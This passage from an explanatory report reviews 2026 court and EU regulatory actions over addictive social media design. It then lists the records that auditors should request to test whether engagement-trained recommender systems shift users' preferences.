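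A larger case ended without a verdict on 26 August, when Meta settled claims by US states that had gone to trial in a federal court in California. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) says the agreement covers 47 states and includes stronger child-safety measures. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* puts the settlement at $17.1 billion and the number of states at 29, and reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

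| Proceeding | Date in 2026 | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, TikTok's addictive design | 6 February | Alleged breach | Preliminary |
| Los Angeles, Meta and YouTube | 25 March | Liable for $6 million | Under appeal |
| EU, Instagram and Facebook's addictive design | 10 July | Alleged breach | Preliminary |
| US states, Meta | 26 August | Settlement of about $17 billion | Approved, no verdict |
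| EU, TikTok's "For You" feed | 6 November | Alleged breach | Preliminary |

The Los Angeles verdict is about harm to one person and the responsibility of the companies that designed the product. Jurors can reach such a verdict without separating the recommender's effects from those of notifications or endless scrolling, or finding out what the model learned from its reward. An auditor can learn even less about these questions from the settlement, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

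### What to request from a platform

Under the DSA, the Commission can require a very large platform to explain how its recommender works and how the company tests it. Approved researchers can request data for studying risks to the public. Courts and a company's own board may also be able to obtain internal records. Whoever has access should ask for the following:

1. *The full reward definition, with its history.* This should include every term, weight and penalty in training and in the final ranking. It shows what the system counts as success and whether satisfaction or quality has any real influence. Auditors should also ask how much each term changes the order of items.

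2. *The discount factor, the length of a step and the point at which rewards stop counting.* Together these give the training horizon. If another model supplies the reward, the auditor needs that model's horizon as well.

3. *Launch criteria and a log of the versions that staff tested.* The log should record the metrics, the length of each test, how many versions staff compared and which ones they rejected. This shows whether a recommender with a short training horizon has been selected for its long-run results. It also shows whether staff have turned down changes that helped users because they lowered engagement.

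4. *Results from long-run holdouts, week by week.* These reveal whether early gains lasted and whether people left. The averages should cover everyone originally assigned to each group. Auditors should ask for survey results and late-night use alongside total time.

5. *Measured preference shifts.* The best evidence would come from a period in which people with different past feeds all saw the same non-personalised one. Differences in what they choose would show that the earlier feeds had changed them, and differences in total use would show whether the change raised engagement. Results for new users are especially valuable. A company that has never made such a measurement has little basis for saying that its feed leaves users' tastes alone.

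6. *Comparisons between recommenders trained with different rewards or horizons.* Results from live tests, combined with measured preference shifts, are the only item here that could show whether training caused a change in users. If the company has compared only engagement, the auditor can ask it to repeat the test and follow it with a shared feed.

7. *The limits and measured effects of any safeguards.* For a system that breaks up repetitive content, this means how many similar videos it allows in a row and how often users still get longer runs. These figures show whether the safeguard works, which the number of people who have switched on a tool does not.
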